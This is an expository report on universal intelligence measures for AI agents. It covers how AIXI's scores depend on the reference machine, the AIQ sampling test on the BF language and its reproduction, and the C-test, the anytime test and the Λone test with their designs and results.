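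A dogmatic AIXI can do badly even in easy tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about π earns an average of 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 it would earn by tossing a coin. Given a row of slot machines, a dogmatic AIXI can stay forever at any machine that pays something, even if another pays more.

### AIXIs that score low and idlers that score high

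With a small enough ε, AIXI follows π for as many opening cycles as we like. Since later rewards count for less and less, we can bring AIXI's expected reward as close as we like to π's in every environment. Leike and Hutter use this to show how much intelligence scores depend on the reference machine.

Suppose we keep Υ on an ordinary machine and look for policies that score badly. A lookup table can store the worst actions for a long opening stretch, so some computable policy comes as close as we like to the lowest possible score. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy scores near the minimum too. (The minimum is slightly above zero, because some environments pay every agent.)

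It is just as easy to keep AIXI fixed and change the measure so that AIXI scores poorly. An environment can give no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever after any other first action. If the measure gives this environment weight 1 − ε, AIXI scores at most ε, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε.

Any computable policy π also scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. If we base Υ on the prior that is dogmatic about π, the top scorer is an AIXI that does almost exactly what π does, so π scores almost as much. Leike and Hutter's example is a policy of doing nothing. However, the maximum on such a machine may be low, so a score close to it need not be high. If π's expected reward at the outset is only 0.3, the best score is also about 0.3, because nearly all the weight is on an environment that punishes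 any deviation from π.

In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, the first action leads either to heaven (full reward forever) or to hell. This environment has a weight of 0.999, and the ordinary mixture has the remaining 0.001. A policy that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 however badly it plays afterwards, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, so Υ on this machine depends almost entirely on the first action. Leike and Hutter concluded that no policy scores in between. Leike's thesis restricts this to deterministic policies, since an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its first action scores about 0.5.

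For agents with a fixed lifetime of m cycles, they also found a machine on which all policies score the same. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key, one bit per cycle, and in each cycle whose bit is 1 it swaps the agent's action for the other one. All keys are equally likely, so the actions that reach the environment are random and the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward. Hibbard had wondered whether a reference machine could make all agents score the same, and this one does for a universal prior that sums over programs.

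AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever the weights, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. If a policy π were not Pareto optimal, another policy would do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history. One of the computable environments reproduces that history, then gives full reward forever if the agent takes π's next action and no reward if it does not. π does better than the other policy in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

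Together with Hibbard's construction, this means that no strict ranking of two agents holds on every reference machine. If A beats B on one machine, B still beats A in some environment, and another machine gives that environment half the weight and the rest almost none. This also applies to Legg and Hutter's series of learners, each supposedly better than the last.

### Demanding short translators

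One could object that nobody would choose such perverse machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine unnatural. One proposal, which goes back to Hutter, is to accept a machine only if an agreed reference machine can simulate it with a short translator. We could also require a short translator in the other direction. Leike and Hutter worked out upper limits on the lengths of both translators for their machines, and Leike's thesis adds a machine named after the logician Kurt Gödel.

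| Bad machine | Extra bits for it to simulate the good machine | What the good machine needs in order to simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| All policies tie for m cycles | m | Descriptions of the good machine and of m |
| Dogmatic about π | −log₂ ε, rounded up | Descriptions of the good machine, π and ε |
| Gödel | 0 | Descriptions of the good machine and of the axioms of arithmetic |

For ε = 0.001, −log₂ ε is 9.97, so the dogmatic machine can run any of the good machine's programs with about 10 extra bits. Forcing AIXI to follow a very bad policy may require a much smaller ε, since ε must be below the reward that the policy can still expect. But the number of extra bits grows slowly as ε shrinks, and an ε of one in a billion billion takes only about 60.

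In the other direction, "do nothing" and "0.001" both have very short descriptions. Most of the translator's length comes from describing the good machine itself, and translators for many harmless machines would have to include that description too. A limit strict enough to exclude the dogmatic machine would therefore probably exclude many reasonable alternatives. As Leike and Hutter remark, the proposal also only moves the problem, because we still have to choose the machine on which to measure the translators.

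The Gödel machine shows that a reference machine can make an agent fail even when the translator has zero length. The agent here is AIXItl, which follows only programs that it has proved never overestimate their reward. While running any program, the Gödel machine also searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, and if it found one, it would output an impossibly high estimate of the reward. Assuming the axioms are consistent, it never finds one and behaves exactly like the good machine. But Gödel proved that such axioms cannot be used to prove their own consistency. An AIXItl that relies on them therefore cannot verify any program, so it has none to follow.

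### Müller's search for a natural machine

Müller tried to define a natural machine without choosing one first, using the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to simulate. In his example, the natural machine needs about a million bits to simulate the rigged one, while the rigged one needs a single bit to simulate the natural one.

He turned this into a random walk. After a machine reads the first bit of its input, it treats the rest as some machine would treat a whole input, so reading a bit amounts to moving to another machine. The walk stays among universal machines, and a coin toss decides the next bit whenever both choices lead to one. A single 1 moves the walk from the rigged machine to the natural one, but getting back takes about a million lucky tosses. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine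 is. Averaging over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give a universal prior that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

Müller proved that no stable pattern exists. He constructed an endless series of universal machines, each a slightly modified copy of the one before. The walk goes from the first machine to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. These probabilities multiply to about 0.29, so a walk that starts at the first machine has at least that chance of never returning to it.

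The walk does settle down on some restricted sets of machines, but we then have to choose between those sets. If we scramble the outputs of all the machines in a suitable set by the same reversible rule, we get another set that is just as suitable. Müller interprets the scrambling as renaming the objects that the strings describe. Someone who records the state of a gas may list the positions of the particles before or after their velocities, and the two formats can give the same state different complexities. He thinks every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail because of this ambiguity. His theorems cover only his own random walk, and the wider claim rests on the renaming argument. In 2016, Leike still described the choice of machine as a big open question.

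### Practice and exploration

Another reply is to give agents time to practise. Hibbard considered counting reward only from a later cycle, after the agent has had a chance to learn, though he noted that learning quickly is itself part of intelligence. A later start would make lucky opening moves less important, but it would not help in the environment where the first action leads to heaven or hell, unless that environment restarted after the practice.

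Practice helps a dogmatic AIXI even less, because it would obey π throughout, leaving its odds at 999 to 1. A trainer could force it to disobey once, and when no punishment followed, AIXI would drop the hypothesis that disobedience leads to hell. But if practice lasted 1,000 cycles, another reference machine would favour an environment in which only disobedience after cycle 1,000 leads to hell.

Leike and Hutter trace the failure to a lack of exploration, which lets the prior's bias survive. One remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. In Thompson sampling, a much older method, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.001,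 each pick has one chance in a thousand of being an environment without the threat. Over 1,000 picks, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of acting at least once as if there were no hell.

Whichever reference machine supplies the prior, both agents in the long run do as well as the best policy could from their current situation. BayesExp does so only on average over time, and only if it does not look too far ahead. Leike points out that this guarantee can mean little, because an agent stuck in a trap where every action earns nothing is already doing as well as it can. Worse, an agent with this guarantee has to explore the traps, since one of them might contain a large reward. The guarantee means more in environments that let an agent recover from its mistakes, because there, under mild conditions on how later rewards are weighted, Thompson sampling's average shortfall per cycle shrinks to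 zero.

More exploration improves the agent but leaves Υ as dependent on the reference machine as before. The guarantee also doesn't cover any finite number of cycles, and nearly all of the reward that Υ counts comes within a finite number of cycles, so an agent that is sure to do well eventually may still have a low score.

### Choosing a machine for its resemblance to the world

Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with numbers as actions and observations. Like much of the physical world, short programs that combine arithmetic with "if" statements tend to respond smoothly to small changes in an agent's actions, so an agent can learn from situations that are similar but not identical. Lower and upper limits on program length would keep the number of environments finite, so the weights would no longer have to shrink towards zero.

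With a finite list of programs, longer ones could be given more weight than shorter ones. Hibbard thought there was a case for this, arguing that Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, but the programs in Υ serve as questions, and longer ones are harder. He kept this argument in the 2009 conference version and remarked that the reviewers had discouraged it.

We can justify choosing a language this way because the resulting environments resemble the ones we care about, not because the choice is neutral. People can disagree about that resemblance, and two sensible languages may still rank the same agents differently. Shane Legg and Joel Veness likewise had to choose one small machine for AIQ, their estimate of Υ from sampled programs. Anyone who reports such a score should name the machine, and can test a ranking by recomputing it on a second one.

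## Estimating universal intelligence by sampling programs

Universal intelligence is an average over environments, and we can estimate an average from a random sample. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test on this idea and called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. (It is not a quotient. They chose the name because people recognise "IQ" as a measure of intelligence.)

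### Drawing environments by coin flips

Sampling makes it unnecessary to compute K. Coin flips produce short programs more often than long ones, in just the proportions that the universal prior requires, so the draw itself supplies the weights. In the earlier example with programs of 3, 5 and 8 bits, 10,000 draws would produce the 3-bit program about 1,250 times, the 5-bit program about 313 times and the 8-bit program about 39 times. A tester who runs the agent once for each draw and takes a plain average has already given simple environments their extra weight. In symbols,

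AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ V̂(π, pᵢ)

where p₁ to p_N are the programs drawn, repeats included, and V̂(π, pᵢ) is the reward that policy π actually earned in a single run with program pᵢ.

These weights differ slightly from those of Υ. Υ weights each environment by its shortest program, whereas a random draw can pick any program that produces the environment. An environment with a 3-bit program and a 5-bit program therefore gets a weight of 1/8 + 1/32 instead of 1/8. The tester also never learns how complex an environment is, only the length of the program drawn. Finding the complexity would take a lot of computation. For the C-test, an earlier test of sequence completion, establishing the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than 2 trillion programs.

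Some programs never reply to the agent, so Legg and Veness discard any program that exceeds 1,000 steps in a cycle. They argue that, in practice, a program that takes too long is no more useful to a tester than one that never stops.

Legg and Veness also dropped the rule that an environment's total reward must never exceed 1, which a tester cannot check. Instead, they count all cycles equally and stop after a fixed number, called an episode. If they had discounted later rewards by 1 per cent per cycle, the first 100 cycles would have carried 63 per cent of the total weight, and whatever an agent had learned after 1,000 cycles would hardly have mattered. But using episodes makes their length part of the measure, although Legg and Hutter had designed Υ to avoid this kind of choice.

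### The BF machine

The test needs a reference machine. Legg and Veness thought that a machine like the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one like Prolog would favour logical rules. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would be closer to the real world but much harder to develop. They chose BF, a tiny language by Urban Müller (not the Müller who looked for a natural machine). Its eight symbols move a pointer along a tape, change the number in the current cell, read input, write output and repeat instructions. BF is easy to sample from because, as they describe it, every program is valid and a single symbol marks its end.

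In each cycle the program can read the agent's latest and earlier actions from an input tape. It then writes a reward and an observation on an output tape. In the standard setting each cell holds one of five symbols, and the test converts the reward symbol to a number between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness added an instruction, %, that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. They also put an extra bit at the start of every program that determines whether all its rewards change sign.

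Three short programs written for this report illustrate the effect of the sign change. They assume that blank cells start at 0, symbol 0 gives a reward of −100, and symbol 4 gives a reward of 100.

| Program | What it does in each cycle | Best average reward | Same, with signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `,..` | Writes the agent's action as the reward and again as the observation | 100 | 100 |
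| `,%..` | Replaces the action with a random symbol and writes that twice | 0 | 0 |
| `,>-..` | Ignores the action and always writes symbol 4 | 100 | −100 |

Only the first program rewards learning, because the agent has to discover that action 4 gives the highest reward, or action 0 if the signs are reversed. The third gives every agent the same reward, and the rewards from its two versions cancel out. An agent that acts at random therefore has an expected AIQ of 0. Υ has no such baseline, because an environment that rewards every agent raises every score. Programs like the second and third also keep the highest possible AIQ below 100, since no agent can gain from them.

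Before a run, the test deletes code that cancels itself out, such as `+-`, and discards programs that lack an instruction to read or write. About 90 per cent of programs reply within the 1,000-step limit in every cycle. In a sample of 200,000 acceptable programs that Legg and Veness generated, almost 40 per cent had 10 symbols or fewer, but many had more than 20. Programs of fewer than 5 symbols made dull environments, and Legg and Veness could not understand many of those with about 30 or more.

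### Getting more out of each run

The sampling error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Running the test on several processor cores made it about 10 times faster. Legg and Veness also used three statistical techniques to get the same accuracy from fewer runs.

Stratified sampling divides the programs into groups, here by length and by patterns of symbols, and takes more samples from the groups that add most to the error. Suppose 40 per cent of programs are simple ones on which an agent's rewards have a standard deviation of 10 points, and 60 per cent are complicated ones with a standard deviation of 60. The best allocation is proportional to each group's share multiplied by its standard deviation. This gives a ratio of 4 to 36, so the simple programs get 10 per cent of the runs and the complicated ones get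 90 per cent. The test then averages each group separately and combines the averages in the original proportions of 40 to 60, which keeps the score unbiased. In an actual test of one of the learning agents, the sampler cut the share of programs with 10 symbols or fewer from almost 40 per cent to 20 per cent and took more samples from those with 20 to 40 symbols. The technique gave roughly a fourfold improvement.

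The method of common random numbers compares two agents by running both on the same sample of programs and estimating the difference in their scores directly. With separate samples, one agent could win because its programs were easier. Suppose each score has a standard error of 0.5 points. The difference then has a standard error of 0.71 with separate samples, but 0.22 if both agents use the same programs and their rewards have a correlation of 0.9. Separate samples would need ten times as many programs to reach 0.22. Legg and Veness recommend the method for deciding whether a new version of an agent is an improvement, but they don't report how many fewer programs it needs.

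Running each program twice, with and without the change of sign, also reduces the error. The improvement is very large for the random agent because its two results largely cancel. An agent that learns can do well in both versions, so its results cancel less. For most agents, the improvement was less than a factor of 1.5.

### The order of the agents

Legg and Veness tested six agents on the five-symbol machine. They drew 10,000 samples per test, except for MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation. They also tried many settings of each learning agent to find the best. After episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest score to highest:

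| Agent | How it chooses an action |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how much reward to expect from each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits earlier actions for a later reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and tries out simulated futures, as a rough approximation to AIXI |

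In shorter episodes every learning agent scored lower because it had less time to learn. The order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI lost its lead. Legg and Veness suggest that its complex model of the world is slow to learn but eventually the most powerful, and their first attempts to make it score as well on short runs failed. So whether MC-AIXI counts as more intelligent than HLQ(λ) under AIQ depends on how long the tester lets them practise, and some agents may still have been improving after 100,000 cycles.

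They also varied MC-AIXI's number of simulations per decision and its context depth, using episodes of 50,000 cycles. More simulations consistently raised its score. A greater context depth, which lets it learn a larger model, seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, but the error bars were too wide to be sure. The researchers thought deeper models might help only in longer episodes.

### How far off a score could be

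The published error bars cover only the error from sampling programs at random. Suppose an agent's average reward has a standard deviation of 50 points across programs. With 10,000 programs, the standard error is 50/√10,000 = 0.5, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1 point either side. With 1,000 programs, the interval is about 3 points either side. If stratified sampling is as precise as simple random sampling with four times as many programs, these intervals are half as wide.

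The discarded programs can cause a larger error, and drawing more samples does not reduce it. Suppose an agent scores 50 on the 90 per cent of programs that the test keeps. These contribute 45 points to its average over all programs. The missing tenth could add or subtract at most 10 points, so the full score lies between 35 and 55. If the agent does at least as well as random play on the missing programs, they contribute at least 0, and the range narrows to between 45 and 55. Even then, the missing programs could reverse the order of two agents. An agent that scores 42 on the kept programs trails the first by only 7.2 points before the missing tenth is counted, and the missing tenth could add up to 10 points to its score.

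These are worst cases, since only programs that would eventually reply count as environments in Υ. When Legg and Veness raised the step limit, they saw no measurable effect, which suggests that moderately slow programs make little difference. The experiment could not provide evidence about much slower programs.

Even if both errors were zero, the result would be the agent's average reward on BF programs over a fixed number of cycles. Nobody has shown how close that average is to Υ on the BF machine, let alone on any other.

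### What the expected order proves

As their main evidence for AIQ, Legg and Veness report that agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher in all their tests. They conclude only that the theory behaves as expected when approximated and that no insurmountable difficulty arose, not that the test is proven correct, which no experiment could show.

The agents finished in the expected order, but this is weaker evidence for AIQ than it looks. Six agents can finish in 720 orders, of which only 60 were plausible here. The design of the test puts the random agent at 0, where any agent that learns should beat it. Q(0) is Q(λ) with λ set to 0, so after a thorough search for the best settings, Q(λ) can fall behind only through sampling error. A chance match is still fairly unlikely at 1 in 60, but many other collections of learning tasks would probably have produced the same order. The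 result shows that AIQ can distinguish better learners from worse ones, but not that it measures generality. Testing that would require, for example, a specialist that excels in a few environments and fails in the rest.

All the results also come from one machine, BF. Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols to 2, 10 and 20, lengthened the observations, and swapped the order of reward and observation on the tape. The results stayed qualitatively the same, though agents took longer to learn when there were more possible actions and observations. Legg and Veness call BF a single data point, but are somewhat encouraged that it was the first and only machine they tried, since this makes it less likely to be a special case. It also means they didn't try several machines and report the best. But the variants are all close relatives of BF, so we can't tell from them what would happen on a Lisp-like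 machine or one with simulated physics.

### Vadinský's reproduction

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Ondřej Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiments with newly drawn programs and compared each agent's best score with the original. Positive numbers in the table mean that the agent scored higher in his test.

| Cycles per episode | Freq | Q(0) | Q(λ) | HLQ(λ) | MC-AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
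| 1,000 | −0.1 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.5 ± 0.6 | 3.5 ± 1.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.2 ± 0.6 | −0.2 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.7 | 2.5 ± 1.6 |
| 10,000 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −0.1 ± 1.9 |
| 30,000 | −0.4 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −1.4 ± 0.7 | −1.4 ± 0.7 | −1.6 ± 1.7 |
| 100,000 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The agents ranked in the same order as in the original, and the four simpler learners came within 1.4 points of their original scores, a good reproduction on a scale of 200 points. Still, 13 of the 25 differences have 95 per cent intervals that exclude zero, and sampling error alone should produce only one or two. For the simpler agents, these differences are all negative and occur only in episodes of 10,000 cycles or more. One possible reason is that Vadinský tried only five settings of each simpler agent and may have missed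 the best ones. MC-AIXI differed more, and he did not know its original settings.

Vadinský tried 840 settings of MC-AIXI to see how much they matter. The average score in episodes of 100,000 cycles was 47.5. The 168 settings in which the agent looked only one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, and the 672 in which it looked two to five cycles ahead averaged 49.5. When he grouped settings with similar results, the group averages ranged from 26.8 to 51.9. The same algorithm's score can thus vary by about 25 points depending on its configuration, and Vadinský noted that the differences between configurations were larger than those between agents.

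His results are also consistent with the apparent plateau at a context depth of 8. In the best-performing part of the search, settings with a depth of 8 averaged 51.9, while those with depths of 16 and 32 averaged 50.0. These episodes were twice as long as the ones in which Legg and Veness first saw the plateau, so deeper models did not score higher even with twice the time to learn.

Reporting only the best setting from a large search usually overstates its score, because luck helps determine which setting comes first. If both studies were equally precise, the intervals for MC-AIXI would be consistent with a standard error of about 0.65 points per score. If the errors were also independent, the best of 200 equally good settings would appear about 1.8 points better than it was. Using the same programs for every setting would reduce this effect, and retesting the best setting on new programs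 would remove it.

Vadinský disagreed with Legg and Veness about the effect of the number of actions. He too used machines with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols, and found that average scores on the 20-symbol machine differed significantly from those on each of the other three. Every agent's score except Freq's fell as the number of actions rose, and MC-AIXI's fell most. The ranking of the agents also changed. He suspected that he had tuned the agents too closely to the five-symbol machine. If so, a fair comparison on each new machine requires a new search for good settings. Lengthening the observation from one cell to two or three did not significantly change the average scores, and only MC-AIXI changed its place in the ranking.

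In the full report of this work, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judged the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and to the reference machine. The differences between agents were small, so he thought the environments might not be complex enough. Searching through so many settings also takes a lot of computation.

### Ceilings and breadth

Small differences between agents are hard to interpret without knowing the highest score that any agent could reach. Suppose the agent's actions have no effect on its reward in 45 per cent of the sampled programs. The highest achievable score is then 55, and an agent that scores 50 is nearly perfect. If such programs make up only 5 per cent of the sample, the same agent gets little more than half of the achievable score. Vadinský listed the difference between the theoretical and achievable maximum among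 the open questions about AIQ. He began looking for classes of programs in which the reward is purely random or the agent receives no observation, and continued this work in *Using Semantic Analysis to Improve Environments in the AIQ Test* (2018).

He also proposed two additions based on a critique of universal intelligence by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The first was to account for the computing resources an agent uses. AIQ does not reward efficiency, so MC-AIXI's score is not reduced for using far more computation than Freq. The second was to measure breadth. An agent that earns 50 in every environment has the same AIQ as one that earns 100 in half the sample and 0 in the rest. A tester who already has the reward from each run could report the spread of these rewards as well as their average, with almost no extra work.

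Despite these problems, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) concluded that AIQ was then the most suitable candidate for a practical test of machine intelligence.

### Deep reinforcement learning and language models

The original agents predate the widespread use of neural networks in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) ran two newer methods, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), on the five-symbol machine. Both train a neural network to choose actions directly, using only experience from its current policy. Q-learning, the method behind Q(0) and Q(λ), can also learn from actions that its current policy would not choose.

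Given enough training, VPG and PPO reached about the same maximum AIQ as Q-learning, which dates from 1989. With little training, the differences were large. The two newer methods started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG. The results also depended on how many steps of experience each agent collected before updating its network.

Vadinský and Zeman regard these findings as a sign that AIQ is useful, and the differences in learning speed do match earlier research on the two methods. The similar maximum scores are less encouraging. The three methods may be equally capable in simple environments, or they may all be close to the highest score the BF machine allows. Either way, AIQ shows little of the advantages that lead engineers to choose deep networks for more complicated problems. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský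 and Dvorák, 2025) extended the series to a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

There appears to be no published AIQ score for a language model. The definition allows one, but a full test with 10,000 programs and 100,000 cycles each would require the model to choose a billion actions. At one action per second, that would take about 32 years, though many copies could share the work. With 1,000 cycles per program, it would take about 116 days. The tester would also have to decide how to describe the rewards and observations in the prompt, how much of the history to include, and whether to explain the task. A low score could then result from a poor prompt, just as poor settings gave MC-AIXI scores in the twenties.

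## Building tests from tasks of known complexity

AIQ draws environments of unknown complexity, and its average settles only after thousands of runs, more than any person would complete. The alternative is to work out each task's complexity in advance and set only a few well-chosen tasks. People can take a test that short, so a tester can compare them with machines.

### The C-test

José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado devised the C-test (C for "comprehension") in 1998. As on a page from an IQ test, each item is a series of letters, and the person has to supply the next one. But a program generates the series, and each item's difficulty is calculated as its Levin complexity Kt (program length plus the logarithm of running time). Hernández-Orallo and Dowe print three items in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010).

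| Kt | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The programs run on a very small machine. Legg and Veness describe it as having three registers, each holding one letter, and an alphabet in which a follows z. A program can produce the first series by writing the letter in a register, moving it on three places and repeating. The second series takes two registers. One steps backwards through a, z, y and x, the other steps forwards through a, c, e and g, and the program writes their letters alternately. The third series seems to be missing a letter in print. With a second b after the first, it reads cabb, dbcc, ecdd, where each letter moves on one place from one group to the next, and the answer d fits.

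A series can have more than one sensible continuation. After a, b, c the next letter could be d, or a if the series repeats every three letters. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado therefore counted only patterns that explain every letter without exception, and kept a series only if no second pattern of similar complexity fitted it. A pattern that is 6 bits more complex than the simplest one is 64 times less probable. A wide gap in complexity also makes the choice of reference machine less important, because a different machine would change the answer only if it closed the gap. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that this reduces both problems without completely solving them.

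To be sure that a pattern is the simplest, the test's designer has to try every simpler program, which is why a 15-symbol program takes 2 trillion runs. A computer running a million programs a second would need 23 days for that item. If the number of runs keeps growing at the same rate, a 20-symbol program would take about 800 years. The designer does this work only once, before anyone takes the test, but it limits the C-test to short patterns.

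In preliminary trials, people did worse on items with a higher calculated complexity, and their scores correlated with their results on a conventional IQ test. The first finding is more interesting because the calculation used no data about people, whereas designers of ordinary tests grade an item by how many people fail it. The correlation with IQ is less surprising because many IQ tests contain series of this kind. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call that correlation high but give neither a coefficient nor the number of people tested.

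A good score on such items means much less for machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, argued that relatively simple programs can do well on conventional IQ tests that small children would certainly fail. The solver described in *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* looks for patterns in number series using only the limited resources of a model of human cognition. It solved 28 of the 38 series in an IQ test, more than the average person, while the mathematical packages Maple, Mathematica and WolframAlpha solved 9, 9 and 12. Skill at series tends to go along with other mental abilities in people, which is why IQ tests can use it as a measure, but it need not do so in a program written to solve series. Legg and Veness add that completing a series never requires exploration, since the letters are the same whatever the solver does.

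### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that used interactive environments and would suit a person, an ape or a program of any speed. They called it an anytime test because, like an anytime algorithm, it gives a rough score whenever the tester stops it. They started from Υ and changed almost every part of it.

| Feature of Υ | Problem in a test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity is K | No program computes it, and an environment may take hours to reply | Program length plus the logarithm of the slowest reply in the first n cycles |
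| Every environment counts, simple ones most | About 16 environments carry about 95 per cent of the weight | A finite sample without repeats, whose difficulty follows the agent's results |
| Some environments ignore the agent | They cannot separate good agents from bad ones | At every point, some choice of actions must still affect the reward |
| Rewards are positive and add up | Any agent gains simply by acting more often | Rewards run from −1 to 1, the test averages them, and random play earns 0 |
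| Time does not matter | A very slow agent scores as well as a fast one | Each environment lasts for a set time, which grows during the test |

The new complexity measure gives an environment a value of 30 if its program has 20 bits and its slowest reply takes 1,024 steps. Without the limit of n cycles, an environment that checks whether the number of the current cycle is prime would have infinite complexity, because its replies take longer and longer. The measure is computable but still takes a lot of computation, because the slowest reply could follow any sequence of actions. With three possible actions and 20 cycles, a single program requires checking about 3.5 billion sequences.

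The rule that actions must always matter excludes the environment in which the first action leads to heaven or hell. It still allows mistakes that an agent can never undo, as long as the agent's later actions affect its rewards. Draughts breaks the rule because a player can reach a position where every move loses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest repairing the game by giving more points for losing after 45 moves than after 25. But their rule accepts any difference in reward, however small. Suppose the right first action leads to rewards of 0.99 or 1 forever, depending on the agent's later actions, and the wrong one leads to −0.99 or −1. This environment satisfies the rule, and random play earns 0 on average, yet a lucky first move decides almost the whole score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention that a tester could require a minimum difference, which would remove the most extreme cases.

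In one of their examples of balanced rewards, a robot has three buttons, one for each of three cells. In each cycle, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of the cells, in one of four equally likely arrangements, and the black ball is never in the first cell. The robot earns 1 for pressing the button of the white ball, −1 for the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2, and one that always presses the second or the third averages −1/4. Random pressing averages 0, and a robot that looks at the balls can earn 1 every time. Legg and Veness took the zero baseline of AIQ from this proposal.

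Averaging gives agents a new way to cheat. An agent could press buttons at random until its average happened to be positive and then stop. To prevent this, the test ignores more of an agent's record the longer it stays idle. If an agent makes ten moves in the first six seconds of a minute and then stops, it has been active for a tenth of the time, so only the first of its ten moves counts.

The test begins with the simplest environments and allows one microsecond for the first. Each environment lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before. After an average reward of R, the complexity is multiplied by 1 + R/2, so it rises by half after a perfect result and falls by half after the worst. This rule discourages agents from failing on purpose to get back to easy tasks. After a perfect result, an agent would have to score −0.67 to return to its previous level of complexity, and its average over the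 two environments would be only 0.17. If any negative result sent the agent back a full level, a score of −0.01 would be enough, and its average would be almost 0.5.

This schedule penalizes slow agents. The first 35 environments last less than a second each, so a person can do almost nothing in them and scores about 0. A test of just over six minutes covers 47 environments, and a person who averages 0.5 in the last 12 scores 0.13 overall. The test would have to run for 49 days to include as many longer environments as short ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted speed to count, but they allow a tester who knows something about the examinee to start with longer periods. They also describe an untimed version that limits the number of actions instead. Its first ten environments take 179 actions, or about 12 minutes at four seconds each. They recommend giving both versions, since an agent that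 does badly on the timed test and well on the untimed one is probably intelligent but slow.

The result no longer estimates Υ, because every environment the agent plays has equal weight and the choice of environments depends on how well the agent does. An advantage is that no single environment can determine half the score, as one could on Hibbard's machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe justify the change by arguing that complex environments contain simpler ones. An environment might behave like one simple game if the agent first goes left and like another if it goes right. An average over hard environments would then include performance in easy ones, and it should stabilize as the environments become more complex. They had not confirmed that this happens with their measure of complexity.

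Calculated complexity is also an unreliable guide to difficulty in interactive tasks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe show that a complex environment can be easy. One of their examples becomes complicated only after one particular sequence of n actions, so an agent choosing at random between two actions has one chance in 2^n of ever reaching the complicated part. A simple environment can also look complex, although they maintain that this cannot happen. A short program can compute the digits of π, but an agent rewarded for predicting the next digit would see only noise unless it recognised the number.

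### People against Q-learning

The anYnt project set out to build such a test. According to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, the ultimate goal was to let science measure higher animals, people and machines in one universal and practical way. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, by Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, describes one of the project's prototypes. Generating programs at random and discarding the unsuitable ones would have taken far too much computation, so the researchers designed a family of environments that all satisfy the rules.

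Each environment consists of cells joined by arrows, and an action moves the agent along an arrow. The researchers avoided an ordinary grid because people and many animals have an inborn sense of direction, and a programmer could easily build one into a machine. Two objects called Good and Evil move around the cells in a repeating pattern. Good leaves a positive reward in its cell, Evil leaves a negative one, and the agent collects whatever is in the cell it enters. Since the same kind of program controls both objects, random play earns 0 on average.

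The Λone test has seven environments, with three to nine cells each. The smallest lasts 20 steps and the largest 80. All seven together take 350 steps, or about 23 minutes at four seconds per step. People play on a screen with meaningless symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil, for instance, would have revealed its role.

The project ran two experiments in 2011. In the first, Q-learning, the simple algorithm that also took the AIQ test, played environments of different complexity. It scored lower in the more complex ones and did better than random play, as the researchers had hoped. In the second, people and Q-learning played the same environments, and the people did no better than the algorithm. Legg and Veness, who summarise the two experiments together, mention environments with 3, 6 and 9 states, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say the comparison with people used the Λone prototype,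 which has all seven sizes.

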